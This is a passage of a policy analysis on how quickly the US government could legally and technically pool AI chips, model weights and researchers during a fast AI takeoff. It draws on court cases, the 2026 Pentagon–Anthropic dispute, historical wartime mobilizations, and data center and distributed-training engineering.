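A government may not need to compel anyone if it can pay. Companies already rent whole data centers from each other, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, and a contract can also cover a license to model weights and jobs for researchers. Negotiations could take only days if the government and the owners had agreed on standby terms beforehand. Contracting is the only one of these routes that can cover chips, weights and people together without a new law.

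The five big American labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Renting that many for a year would cost about $107 billion at $2 an hour each, a round price chosen for illustration. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for all its work under the Defense Production Act in fiscal 2027, and that the Act's own fund may carry over only $750 million in unspent money. The government would not have to pay all of the rent, since the leading company could keep paying for its own chips with investors' money. But displaced customers and owners would want compensation, and the government would have to ask Congress for much of that money.

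Even money already in the budget can be hard to redirect. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap law of September 2026 bars agencies from starting any project that had no funding in fiscal 2026. The ban lasts until December 11 or until Congress passes full-year funding. An emergency AI project begun in October would have had to fit inside an existing program or wait for an exception.

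### A new act of Congress

Congress could remove most of these limits. It could authorize the president to requisition chips, order companies to hand over weights in return for compensation, and provide the money. It could even draft researchers, though they might not do their best work under compulsion.

The stopgap law took 25 days from the first vote to the signature, even with large majorities in both chambers. The Senate passed it 90–6 on August 8, the House passed it 370–48 on September 1, and the president signed it the next day. The DPA Modernization Act has moved much more slowly. A House committee approved it 41–0 on April 15, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by August 13. That bill is routine and has no crisis behind it, and Congress has sometimes passed emergency laws within days. Still, a government should not count on getting a complicated new law during a fast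 takeoff, when hundreds of legislators would have to be convinced that the takeoff was real. Drafting the law in advance might save some weeks, but the votes would still depend on how alarmed Congress was.

### Seizure and the steel mills

Seizure can take effect overnight, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) shows how quickly it can fail. During the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. On April 8, he ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running them on the government's behalf.

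The companies sued at once. On April 29 a federal judge ruled against the seizure, and an appeals court suspended that ruling the next day. On May 3 the Supreme Court took the case without waiting for the appeals court to decide it. The justices let the government keep the mills in the meantime but barred it from changing pay or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. On June 2 they ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the authority to seize the mills. The government had held them for 55 days.

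Truman had some seizure powers under existing statutes. Title II of the original Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but the administration told the Court that the procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. Another law of that period still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but Congress wrote it for factories, and it suits data centers poorly. A president today would therefore have weaker statutory support for seizing chips than Truman had for seizing steel. The Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for anything it seized, but payment would not give the president the authority to seize it.

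A 55-day seizure would be more useful to the government in a takeoff than it was in the steel industry. If the leading project used the seized chips for eight weeks, a court could return the chips but could not undo the research. It could order the government to delete copied weights, but the owner would have trouble checking that every copy was gone. This might tempt a president to seize first and litigate later. However, judges could anticipate this and act within days. They could also model an order on the Supreme Court's interim order of May 1952. That order would let officials keep legal control of the data centers but forbid them to switch the chips to anyone else's work, so the leading project would gain nothing from the seizure.

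### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has tried once to force a leading AI company to comply. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him until that Friday to agree. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and to declare the company a supply-chain risk.

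These threats are hard to reconcile, because the Act is for goods that national defense needs, while a supply-chain-risk designation is for suppliers that the government considers too dangerous to use. Some experts told the Associated Press that using the Act this way would be unprecedented and might bring lawsuits (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). By the deadline, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act. It chose the designation and a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products instead. Lawfare argued that the designation went beyond what the statute allows.

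Courts then reached different conclusions about two parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under different laws, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

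| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the ultimatum |
|---|---|---:|
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday | 0 |
| February 27 | The administration announces the designation and the ban | 3 |
| August | The California court rules for Anthropic | 158 to 188 |
| September 25 | The appeals court rules for the government | 213 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks for a rehearing | 231 |
| Mid-November | The September ruling still stands | About 264 |

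The administration went from threat to punishment in three days, and the courts had still not finished almost nine months later. Seven months of legal uncertainty would cover more than half of a one-year takeoff. Unless a judge suspended the order at the start, a president could pool chips for most of a fast takeoff under an order that the courts later find illegal. If a judge did suspend it, the government could win its case only after superintelligence had arrived. In a takeoff of several years, the final ruling would matter much more, and the government would have time to go to Congress if it lost.

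*Youngstown* took only 55 days because the judges treated it as urgent. Courts might also treat a seizure of the country's AI chips as urgent, so the Anthropic case is probably a poor guide to how long litigation over a seizure would last.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is also weak evidence about pooling in general. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for more purposes, and when it could not, it stopped buying from the company. It never tried to obtain the weights, redirect chips or merge teams. Anthropic was also defending principles it had publicly committed to, and there was no emergency.

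In a real takeoff, the leading company might well cooperate, especially if the government offered it most of the country's compute. Amodei already supports legislation that would let the government block risky training. Opposition is more likely to come from rival labs whose chips would go to a competitor and from cloud customers who would lose their service. Owners might be easier to satisfy because the government could pay them. A government that negotiated only with the leading company could therefore reach a quick agreement and still be sued by rival labs or cloud customers.

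Judges may defer more to the president in an emergency, as the September majority did over a smaller danger. But in *Youngstown* the Supreme Court ruled against the president during a war. An order clearly based on a statute would be much more likely to survive in court than one based only on a claim of necessity, which is another reason to keep the Defense Production Act in force.

The dispute may have made that harder. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warn that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. Most of the Act needs regular renewal, so a president who uses it aggressively in ordinary times could lose it before a takeoff.

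### Step by step or all at once

AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke doubt that the US government would consolidate the companies. They expect "soft nationalization", in which the government adds controls one at a time as its security concerns grow. It might begin with monitoring, then set security rules, restrict who may use the models, limit large training runs, classify some research, and take a role in management or a block of shares. They see full nationalization as a last resort.

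Cheng and Katzke see practical obstacles to a government takeover of AI companies. Companies such as Google and Microsoft are enormous, and their AI labs are closely tied to the rest of their business, so a takeover would be expensive and meet fierce resistance from shareholders and in court. American policymakers also tend to believe that private competition produces better technology. Most importantly, Cheng and Katzke think the government can get what it wants without owning the companies. It can keep a model away from China, or use it to defend military networks, while the company keeps selling chatbots.

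The usual reply is that this describes a government that is only moderately worried. Officials who believed superintelligence was a year away might try to resolve legal and financial obstacles within a week. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* makes a similar case about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that broad laws on military technology already give the government enough leverage, and that governments readily make new laws in a crisis. Officials could also start informally, by visiting the labs and asking to follow their progress, with an implicit threat of legal action.

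That author admits having no legal expertise, and the essay's list of applicable statutes came from chatbots, so the list is weak evidence of how a judge would respond. *Youngstown* is a fairly direct counterexample to the idea that a government does what it wants in a crisis, since Truman lost and gave the mills back. Still, the argument is stronger for control than for pooling. A company that faces prosecution, the loss of federal contracts and hostile regulators may agree to a great deal without a court order, but it is less clear that Amazon would break its contracts with thousands of customers because officials asked.

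Events in 2026 mostly fit the step-by-step view. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give federal agencies access to advanced models up to 30 days before wider deployment, as SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026) reports. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concludes that federal leverage under the order comes from incentives and partnership, not compulsion. In September, AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The February ultimatum shows that the same administration can also act abruptly, but it ended with the government pushing a company away.

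The difference between the two views matters most in a fast takeoff. Cheng and Katzke expect government involvement to grow over perhaps two to five years, so only the first few controls would be in place during a one-year takeoff. Those controls wouldn't give the leading project any extra chips, but they could shorten the recognition stage, and officials would already know whom to contact. In a slow takeoff, the government could gradually build up to reallocation without a dramatic takeover, if it wanted to.

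### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) describes its job as coordinating the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI. It reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Trump gave no details of its powers, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so it is unclear whether it could direct the pooling of national AI compute.

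The Force adopted its charter on October 15, at its first official meeting. That began a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk and did not discuss any new laws or rules. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, but announced no penalty.

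Nothing public suggests that the Force can order a company to give up chips, weights or staff. A task force cannot give itself that kind of authority, though its leaders have some through their own offices. Emil Michael is a defense undersecretary, and the Pentagon regularly issues priority-rated contracts. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which the Attorney General consults about voluntary agreements between competitors. Scott Kupor runs the federal personnel office, which could help hire researchers. Because these officials already meet, deciding to consolidate might take days instead of weeks.

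The Force could also help the government recognize a takeoff. Michael is building a system for AI labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The most useful warning for pooling would be that a company's AI had begun to do most of the company's research, but the company might not see that as a problem to report.

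## Historical cases of rapid state takeover and mobilization

No government has yet pooled a country's AI chips, but governments have quickly taken over or redirected other industries. Four dates make the cases comparable: when leaders decided to act, when the government had legal control, when the effort first produced something useful, and when it reached full operation. The time between these dates depended mostly on how much the existing machines had to change.

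### Railroads and a steelworks

The closest match to pooling chips is probably the US takeover of the railroads in World War I. Competing companies owned the tracks and trains, and nobody ran them as one network. When the country entered the war in April 1917, railroad executives formed the Railroads' War Board to coordinate the lines voluntarily. The board pooled some freight cars and coal supplies, according to the encyclopedia article *Railroad Administration, U.S*, but the companies found it hard to unify much else without the government.

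Shippers made things worse by holding on to empty freight cars in case they could not get more. In late November the board ordered the railroads east of Chicago to pool all their locomotives, freight cars, terminals and track rights. A week later, according to Financial History (2024), federal regulators told Congress that voluntary action might never be enough. They suggested that the government either suspend most antitrust law so that the railroads could run as one organization, or take them over.

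President Wilson took control of almost every railroad in the United States from noon on December 28, 1917, two days after signing the order (Wilson, 1917, *Proclamations, 1917*). The companies' directors, officers and employees kept running the trains, but they had to obey a director general, William McAdoo. He could clear other traffic off the lines to make room for troops and war supplies. McAdoo was to negotiate compensation afterward. Wilson could move this fast because Congress had given presidents the power in August 1916.

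The trains were useful to the army from the first day of the takeover, but they were already running before it. The takeover was meant to relieve congestion, and no single date marks when it succeeded.

Britain took over a steelworks even faster in 2025, against the owner's wishes. The Chinese company Jingye owned British Steel, whose Scunthorpe plant has the country's last two working blast furnaces. Blast furnaces are costly and difficult to restart once they cool. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026), officials advised ministers on March 28 to let Jingye close the furnaces, because they saw no affordable way to keep them going. On March 31, they learned that cancelled orders and diverted cargoes had left the plant within days of running too low on raw materials.

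The UK Parliament passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* in one day, Saturday, April 12. Jingye said in a statement carried by the news agency AAP that this took six hours. The emergency law lets a minister direct how a steel company uses its assets. Officials and consultants reached the site that evening, and Jingye's representatives lost access to the plant and the company's accounts. Raw materials arrived at the port on April 15. On April 22, British Steel announced that both furnaces would keep running.

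Running the plant well was harder. The National Audit Office found that production had been below target almost every week since the takeover, partly because of old equipment and too little spending on maintenance. The government had set no budget for the intervention and had spent £377 million by the end of January 2026.

The government also put off deciding who would own the company. A minister had promised to repeal the emergency law as quickly as possible, but in May 2026 the government announced a second law (*Bill that could nationalise British Steel takes first step through Parliament*). The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* received royal assent on July 15, two months after its introduction. The state became the owner 15 months after it took control, and it had still not decided whether to compensate Jingye, according to ABC News' *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned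 British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026). A government that needs chips quickly could also take control first and settle compensation later, if the law allowed it.

### Car plants in World War II

American car factories took longer to mobilize because they had to change what they made. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) reports that the government at first asked companies to make arms and achieved little. After Germany invaded France in May 1940, President Roosevelt revived an advisory commission to organize arms production, but it could not force companies to comply. Car sales were recovering from the Depression, and the companies considered defense contracts riskier than cars. Only 8% of their workforce was making defense goods at that stage.

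William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who led the production effort, persuaded the car companies in April 1941 to cut output by about 20% starting in August. A rival agency then announced a 50% cut without consulting Knudsen's staff. After much argument, Knudsen announced a mandatory cut of 43%.

The attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 ended the bargaining. The government froze car sales on January 1, 1942, and Roosevelt created the War Production Board on January 16, as *The Auto Industry Goes to War* recounts. At its first meeting on January 20, the board told carmakers to stop production once they had filled their January quotas. Ford's last V-8 car left the assembly line on February 10, according to The Henry Ford's *Workers Celebrate Last Ford V-8 Car Made for the Duration*.

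The auto industry's defense work grew by 46% in the next two months, and by July about 95% of the industry was working on defense. The 95% figure overstates how complete the conversion was, because the defense share of a company's work rises when it stops making cars, even if it makes no more tanks than before.

The January order also built on more than a year of preparation. In October 1941, the companies expected to do 62% of their defense work in new plants the government was paying for. One was Chrysler's tank plant near Detroit. WW2DB's *15 Aug 1940* dates the contract to August 15, 1940, and the first tank's delivery to April 24, 1941, a little over eight months later. Machine tools often took 6 to 12 months to arrive. Without this preparation, the factories would have had far less defense work to do when car production stopped.

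Wanek also shows why a government should be careful when asking owners how much capacity they can spare. Early estimates of how much of the car industry's plant could switch to war work ranged from 15% to 50%, and the industry's own figures were at the low end. A senior War Department official later testified that the companies had supplied inaccurate data, though there is no direct evidence that they did so on purpose. A Senate committee noted that the companies changed their position only after they could no longer make cars. Cloud companies might also give low estimates at first of how many chips they can spare.

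Practice in peacetime saved a lot of time. Before the war, the army gave some companies "educational orders", contracts to learn how to make a weapon and test the production methods. Winchester estimated that its order let it begin full-scale production of the M1 rifle a year earlier. A paid one-week rehearsal at a cloud company's data center might also save time when a government needs to pool AI compute.

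### The atomic bomb and COVID-19 vaccines

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had no working factories to take over. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of such bombs in a letter dated August 2, 1939, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Timeline*. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that October, which the Department of Energy (2010) calls the first of many decisions that led to the project. He told his science adviser Vannevar Bush to go ahead on October 9, 1941, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018).

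Physicists produced the first sustained chain reaction on December 2, 1942. According to *How the Manhattan Project Gained Momentum in Building the Atomic Bomb*, Roosevelt authorized a full-scale plant to make material for the bomb on December 28. The National Park Service reports that the B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, started on September 26, 1944, and reached full plutonium production in February 1945, and that the first bomb test followed on July 16, 1945. The test came 45 months after the go-ahead to Bush and about two and a half years after the first chain reaction.

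The US government mostly bought what it needed for Operation Warp Speed, the COVID-19 vaccine program it began in May 2020. By October 15 it had committed more than $10 billion to six vaccine candidates, according to the federal auditor GAO. Companies saved time by starting to manufacture doses while their trials were still under way, so some would be ready if a vaccine worked. Regulators authorized the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 11, about seven months after the program began.

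The program deserves only part of the credit for that date. BioNTech had started work in mid-January, and Pfizer's chief executive said the company took no Warp Speed money for development, according to the encyclopedia article *Operation Warp Speed*. Production then ran late. The contracts expected Pfizer and Moderna to deliver 55 million doses by the end of the year, well below the program's public targets. Moncef Slaoui, who led the program, said of the delays, "that's life in manufacturing of vaccines", in an interview published by WGCU News (2021).

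### How long each step took

The table also shows how long governments took to decide after a first warning, though choosing that warning takes some judgment. We used US entry into World War I in April 1917 for the railroads, and Jingye's statement in July 2024 that it would have to close the furnaces for British Steel. We used the invasion of France for the car and tank plants, the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 for the vaccines, and Einstein's letter for the bomb. Times are in rounded months unless the table gives another unit.

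| Case | First warning to decision | Decision to legal control | Decision to first useful output | Decision to full operation | First warning to first useful output |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---:|
| Railroads, 1917 | 9 | 2 days | 2 days | No clear date | 9 |
| British Steel, 2025 | 9 | Same day | 10 days | Still usually below target after 9 | 9 |
| Car plants, 1942 | 20 | Same day | About 3 | About 6 | 23 |
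| Chrysler tank plant, 1940 | 3 | By contract | 8 | No clear date | 11 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | 4 | By contract | 7 | More than 7 | 11 |
| Atomic bomb, 1941 | 26 | No takeover | 45 | 46 | 71 |

Here, the atomic bomb counts as fully operational from August 1945, when the United States dropped two on Japan (Department of Energy, *Timeline of Events*).

The dates mostly support the idea that a government can get control in days but must wait months or years for new output. However, they make getting control look a little faster than it was, because the public record of a decision is often the order itself, which makes the dates of decision and control nearly the same. British ministers, for example, were asking for money to buy raw materials on April 2, ten days before the act.

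The two quickest results are also the least impressive, because the trains and furnaces only had to keep running as before. Car plants needed about three months to expand work already under way. New factories took eight months when engineers knew roughly what to build, and far longer when scientists first had to find out whether the product was possible.

In most of these cases, governments took longer to decide than a fast takeoff would easily allow. In the earlier illustration, an unprepared government took three months for recognition and decision together, but the median in the table is nine months. Using nine months would raise that government's consolidation time from 10 months to 16, so it would need its first warning more than four months before a one-year takeoff began.

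If the first warning instead comes on the first day of takeoff, a government on the railroad or steelworks timetable would have about three months to use the pooled chips in a one-year takeoff. On the vaccine or tank timetable it would have about one month, and on the car or bomb timetable the takeoff would end before it had pooled the chips. In a three-year takeoff, the car timetable would leave 13 months, but the bomb timetable would still be far too slow.

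METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled may already have been the warning. If so, nine months from November 2026 is August 2027, about when the AI Futures Project's extrapolation of research taste puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher.

### How far chips resemble railroads

Existing chips are more like working railroads than unbuilt bomb plants, because they already run and have trained staff to operate them. A data center can switch from one company's model to another's without new buildings, much as a railroad could carry shells instead of furniture. The government could also leave the managers in place, as Wilson did with the railroads, and change only whose work gets priority.

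AI chips also look easier to convert than car plants, because most are far less tied to one product. In early 1942, *Conversion*, a booklet from the government's Office for Emergency Management, estimated that a quarter of the car industry's facilities were already making military vehicles much like its normal products. Another quarter was too specialized for war work, and the remaining half needed extensive retooling and extra machines from elsewhere.

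The comparison with railroads is weaker when a project needs many companies' chips at once. Freight cars could run on other railroads' tracks, but software written for Google's chips may need a lot of work before it runs well on Nvidia's. The army also knew what it wanted to ship, whereas an AI project with five times as many chips needs enough research taste to use them well.

The railroad case offers no close parallel to pooling researchers from rival companies, but the carmakers' wartime cooperation is an encouraging one. After Pearl Harbor, carmakers set up a council through which they shared production methods and licensed patents to each other. They had unusually little to lose by sharing, because none of them could sell cars. An AI company would risk more, since its methods are among its most valuable assets and sharing them could decide which company leads after the emergency.

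When Britain converted small factories to war production, some firms worried that competitors still making their old products would keep their customers after the war. The Office for Emergency Management gives the example of three makers of shoe eyelets, two of which would switch to rivets while the third made all the eyelets. The government took steps to help converted firms get their business back. A government could similarly leave one AI company to serve the public while using the other companies' chips for research. It would probably need to promise the others similar help.

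Design changes could also keep disrupting a pooled project. Ford had to make 372 changes to the first design of the B-24 bomber, which took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. During a takeoff, the best training methods might change every few weeks, and teams that had just agreed on one way of working would have to start again. AI could not make rival managers agree any faster, though it could do much of the technical work of adapting that wartime engineers had to do by hand.

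A hostile owner is another difference from 1917. British Steel's raw materials ran low while the government was still negotiating with Jingye, its owner. An AI company that expected a takeover could do more damage in less time. It could sign long contracts with foreign customers, or its best researchers could leave. A government would therefore do better to negotiate a friendly deal or to issue the takeover order very soon after the first rumor.

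### Failures, and the lack of a visible emergency

The table probably makes governments look faster than they are, because people remember the efforts that worked. The Department of Energy notes that the Manhattan Project was the only atomic bomb effort of World War II that succeeded, so a row for any of the others would have no date for first useful output. GAO reports that regulators had authorized only two of Warp Speed's six vaccine candidates by the end of January 2021. A row for Truman's seizure of the steel mills would show that the government gained legal control quickly, but the Supreme Court ended the seizure after 55 days.

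Attempts that never began are even harder to count. The War Department drafted four plans for mobilizing industry between 1930 and 1939, and Roosevelt rejected the last one because he did not want to hand the economy to a single agency or face the political consequences of strict controls in peacetime. A fair estimate of how long governments take would have to include cases like this, in which officials saw a need but their leaders chose not to act. The intervals are therefore closer to what a government can achieve when things go well than to what it should expect.

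Most of the governments in the table could also point to a visible emergency, such as a war, a pandemic or a furnace days from cooling. Wilson could use his power over the railroads only in wartime. The car industry shows how much a shock can change policy. Before Pearl Harbor, Knudsen spent months bargaining over a partial cut in car production, but six weeks after the attack, a new board stopped production altogether.

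A takeoff might never provide such a day, since its early months could look unremarkable from outside. The atomic bomb is the closest parallel here, because experts were warning about a technology that nobody had yet seen work. Of these cases, it also took the longest to get from first warning to decision. Officials today have much better evidence than Roosevelt had in 1939, including published measurements and AI systems they can try themselves. But the companies that would lose their chips have far more money and influence than the physicists of 1939 did.

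The War Department's plans had a related flaw. As Wanek explains, they counted from a mobilization day that began with a declaration of war and made no provision for large-scale mobilization before then. Congress never passed a bill to put them into effect in a national emergency. When France fell in 1940, the United States needed to rearm but was still at peace. A plan for pooling compute would need a different trigger, such as AI doing a measured share of AI research without people, and officials would have to agree on the trigger before it was reached.

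## Engineering times for chips, model weights and researchers

Once a government has the right to use a country's AI chips, engineers still have to get them working for one project. This could take a month or two if the chips stay in their current buildings and run many separate jobs. It could take longer than a fast takeoff if the project involves moving the chips to one secure site, or clearing rival researchers for secret work and merging them into one team.

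### Taking over chips where they stand

The best evidence on the speed of reallocation is Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center built by xAI, now part of SpaceX. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would get more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a slightly slower handover, with capacity growing through May and June. Epoch AI's timeline of the site, *Colossus 1*, dates the announcement to May 6, 2026, and assumes that Anthropic began using the chips on June 1. The handover of a large data center therefore took one to two months, not counting the negotiations.

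Conditions were unusually good for moving Anthropic's work onto SpaceX's chips. SpaceX was training its next model at a different site, so it probably had less work to move off them. Claude already ran on Nvidia chips, and Anthropic wanted the extra ones mainly to serve more users, a job that splits easily into separate requests. A government would often be taking chips that someone else was using, for a model that had never run on that type of chip.

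Either side can also end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If other large cloud contracts have similar clauses, an owner could clear a site for the government within three months without breaching its customers' contracts. But if the government's agreement had the same clause, the owner could take the site back just as quickly, so the project would want a firmer commitment.

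New capacity takes longer to arrive. In the same announcement, Anthropic listed a deal with Amazon that would supply nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and one with Google and Broadcom that would start delivering only in 2027.

### How long it takes to add new compute

Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use.

| Way to get more compute | Size of the investment | Lead time |
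|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The engineering time of zero for renting applies to a few thousand chips at most, which cloud customers could reserve hours or days ahead. Nobody can rent a million chips that way, and renting at the scale of a national project means displacing other customers. Epoch AI found that hourly rental prices per chip rose by about 30% in early 2026 because supply was tight.

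Colossus 1 is the usual example of fast construction. xAI finished the first phase, with about 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes up to two years. The company saved time by converting a former Electrolux building. Epoch AI estimates that the site later lost about a quarter of its capacity for seven weeks in the fall of 2025, while xAI replaced the cooling equipment and finished a third electrical substation.

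More recent figures are close to Epoch AI's range. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a major American data center typically takes 24 months from project approval to running chips, not counting the search for land and the first permits. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. Even at the Colossus pace, construction would take up a third of a one-year takeoff.

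A government could get some new chips sooner by redirecting deliveries. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. The rest were on their way to data centers or waiting for installation. CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months to install delivered chips in early 2025 and only weeks by year's end. Redirecting chips that aren't yet running would delay their buyers' plans but not interrupt anyone's current work.

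### How large a national project could be

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how much compute a US national project could assemble by the end of 2027 if it combined private compute and matched the Apollo program's peak spending as a share of national income, about $244 billion a year. They estimated that it would have 27 million H100-equivalents drawing 7.4 gigawatts, enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. That is about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run.

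The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 27 million of them would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), which matches the estimate.

Most of that growth would come from new chips. Pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times its previous compute. Training runs were growing by about that factor each year, so Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would equal about one year of scaling, and the full project about two.

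They assumed ample money and political support, and that Nvidia's sales would stay on trend, which a war over Taiwan could prevent. They also warned that a lab cannot jump straight to a training run hundreds of times larger, because it has to do trial runs first, one after another.

Later data suggest that the chip count was too low. The United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That is about 12 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been running at the end of that year. Epoch AI expected world compute to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring the American total to 24 to 36 million by the end of the year. The country may therefore reach 27 million about a year early, without any national project.

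The power estimate was also too low, by a larger margin. Berg and Ho multiplied the chips' power needs by 0.4 because training reaches only about 40% of peak speed. But a chip working at 40% of its peak speed usually draws much more than 40% of its full power. Without the 0.4 factor, their calculation gives about 18 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 10 gigawatts of the Nvidia servers then on sale could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. That is a quarter of Berg and Ho's target, using more power than they allowed. More efficient chips would close only part of the gap by 2027.

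This error hardly matters for reallocation, since working chips already have power where they are, but it matters a great deal for relocation. Berg and Ho thought the government could concentrate 7.4 gigawatts in one place by using its emergency powers and gas plants that utilities already planned for 2027. Finding 18 gigawatts in one place would be far harder, because requests to connect even 200 megawatts to the American grid take more than 55 months to process.

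The gain from pooling depends on whose chips the project gets. Four to five times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have been 7 to 8.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 58% to 73% of the American total. The five large labs together had less than that, so to reach it the project would also have to take chips from cloud customers or from businesses such as Meta's advertising. The gain is also shrinking. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If both kept that pace through 2026, the ratio of American compute to OpenAI's would fall from about 7 to about 5.

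### Training one model at distant sites

The pooled chips would be spread across many sites. The largest data center in late 2025, Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, held less than 2% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The project would have to decide whether to train one model across the sites or have them do separate work.

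The simplest way to train one model at several sites is to give each site a full copy. Each site works through its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then average their changes so that they all start the next step from the same weights. At every step, they exchange a set of changes as large as the model itself.

Epoch AI worked out what such a network would need for a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each training step would take about five seconds, so the sites would have to exchange updates within a quarter of a second to slow training by no more than 5%. Light travels through 4,800 kilometers of fiber in about 24 milliseconds, so distance is not a problem. But the hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, and sending its updates in time would take links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity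 of a major transatlantic cable.

The network would still cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. In a takeoff, the permits to dig across many states would be a bigger obstacle than the cost, because getting them could take longer than laying the cable. Companies already have some links. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes an analyst as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. These networks mostly join one company's sites, so a government that pooled Microsoft's chips with Amazon's would probably find much weaker links between them.

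Another option is to communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for many steps before the sites compare results. Let *θ* be the shared weights at the start of a round, and *θₘ* the weights that site *m* reaches after *H* steps. With *M* sites, they compute

Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (*θ* − *θₘ*)

and use Δ to update the shared weights. The total traffic falls by a factor of *H*, and researchers have used values of up to 500 with only a small loss of quality.

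The original method still made every site wait for the slowest one. Google DeepMind removed this problem in April 2026 with a version in which a central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centers can often get from existing connections. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization over the same kind of link.

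*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to what a government would do. The researchers began training a small model, then added chips at other locations partway through. With four times the compute for half of the run's calculations, training took 38% less time, about the most possible. Conventional training with the same extra chips saved only 20%, and it saved nothing when the compute doubled. The models were equally good. If the results hold for larger models, a leading project could add a competitor's data center to a run already under way.

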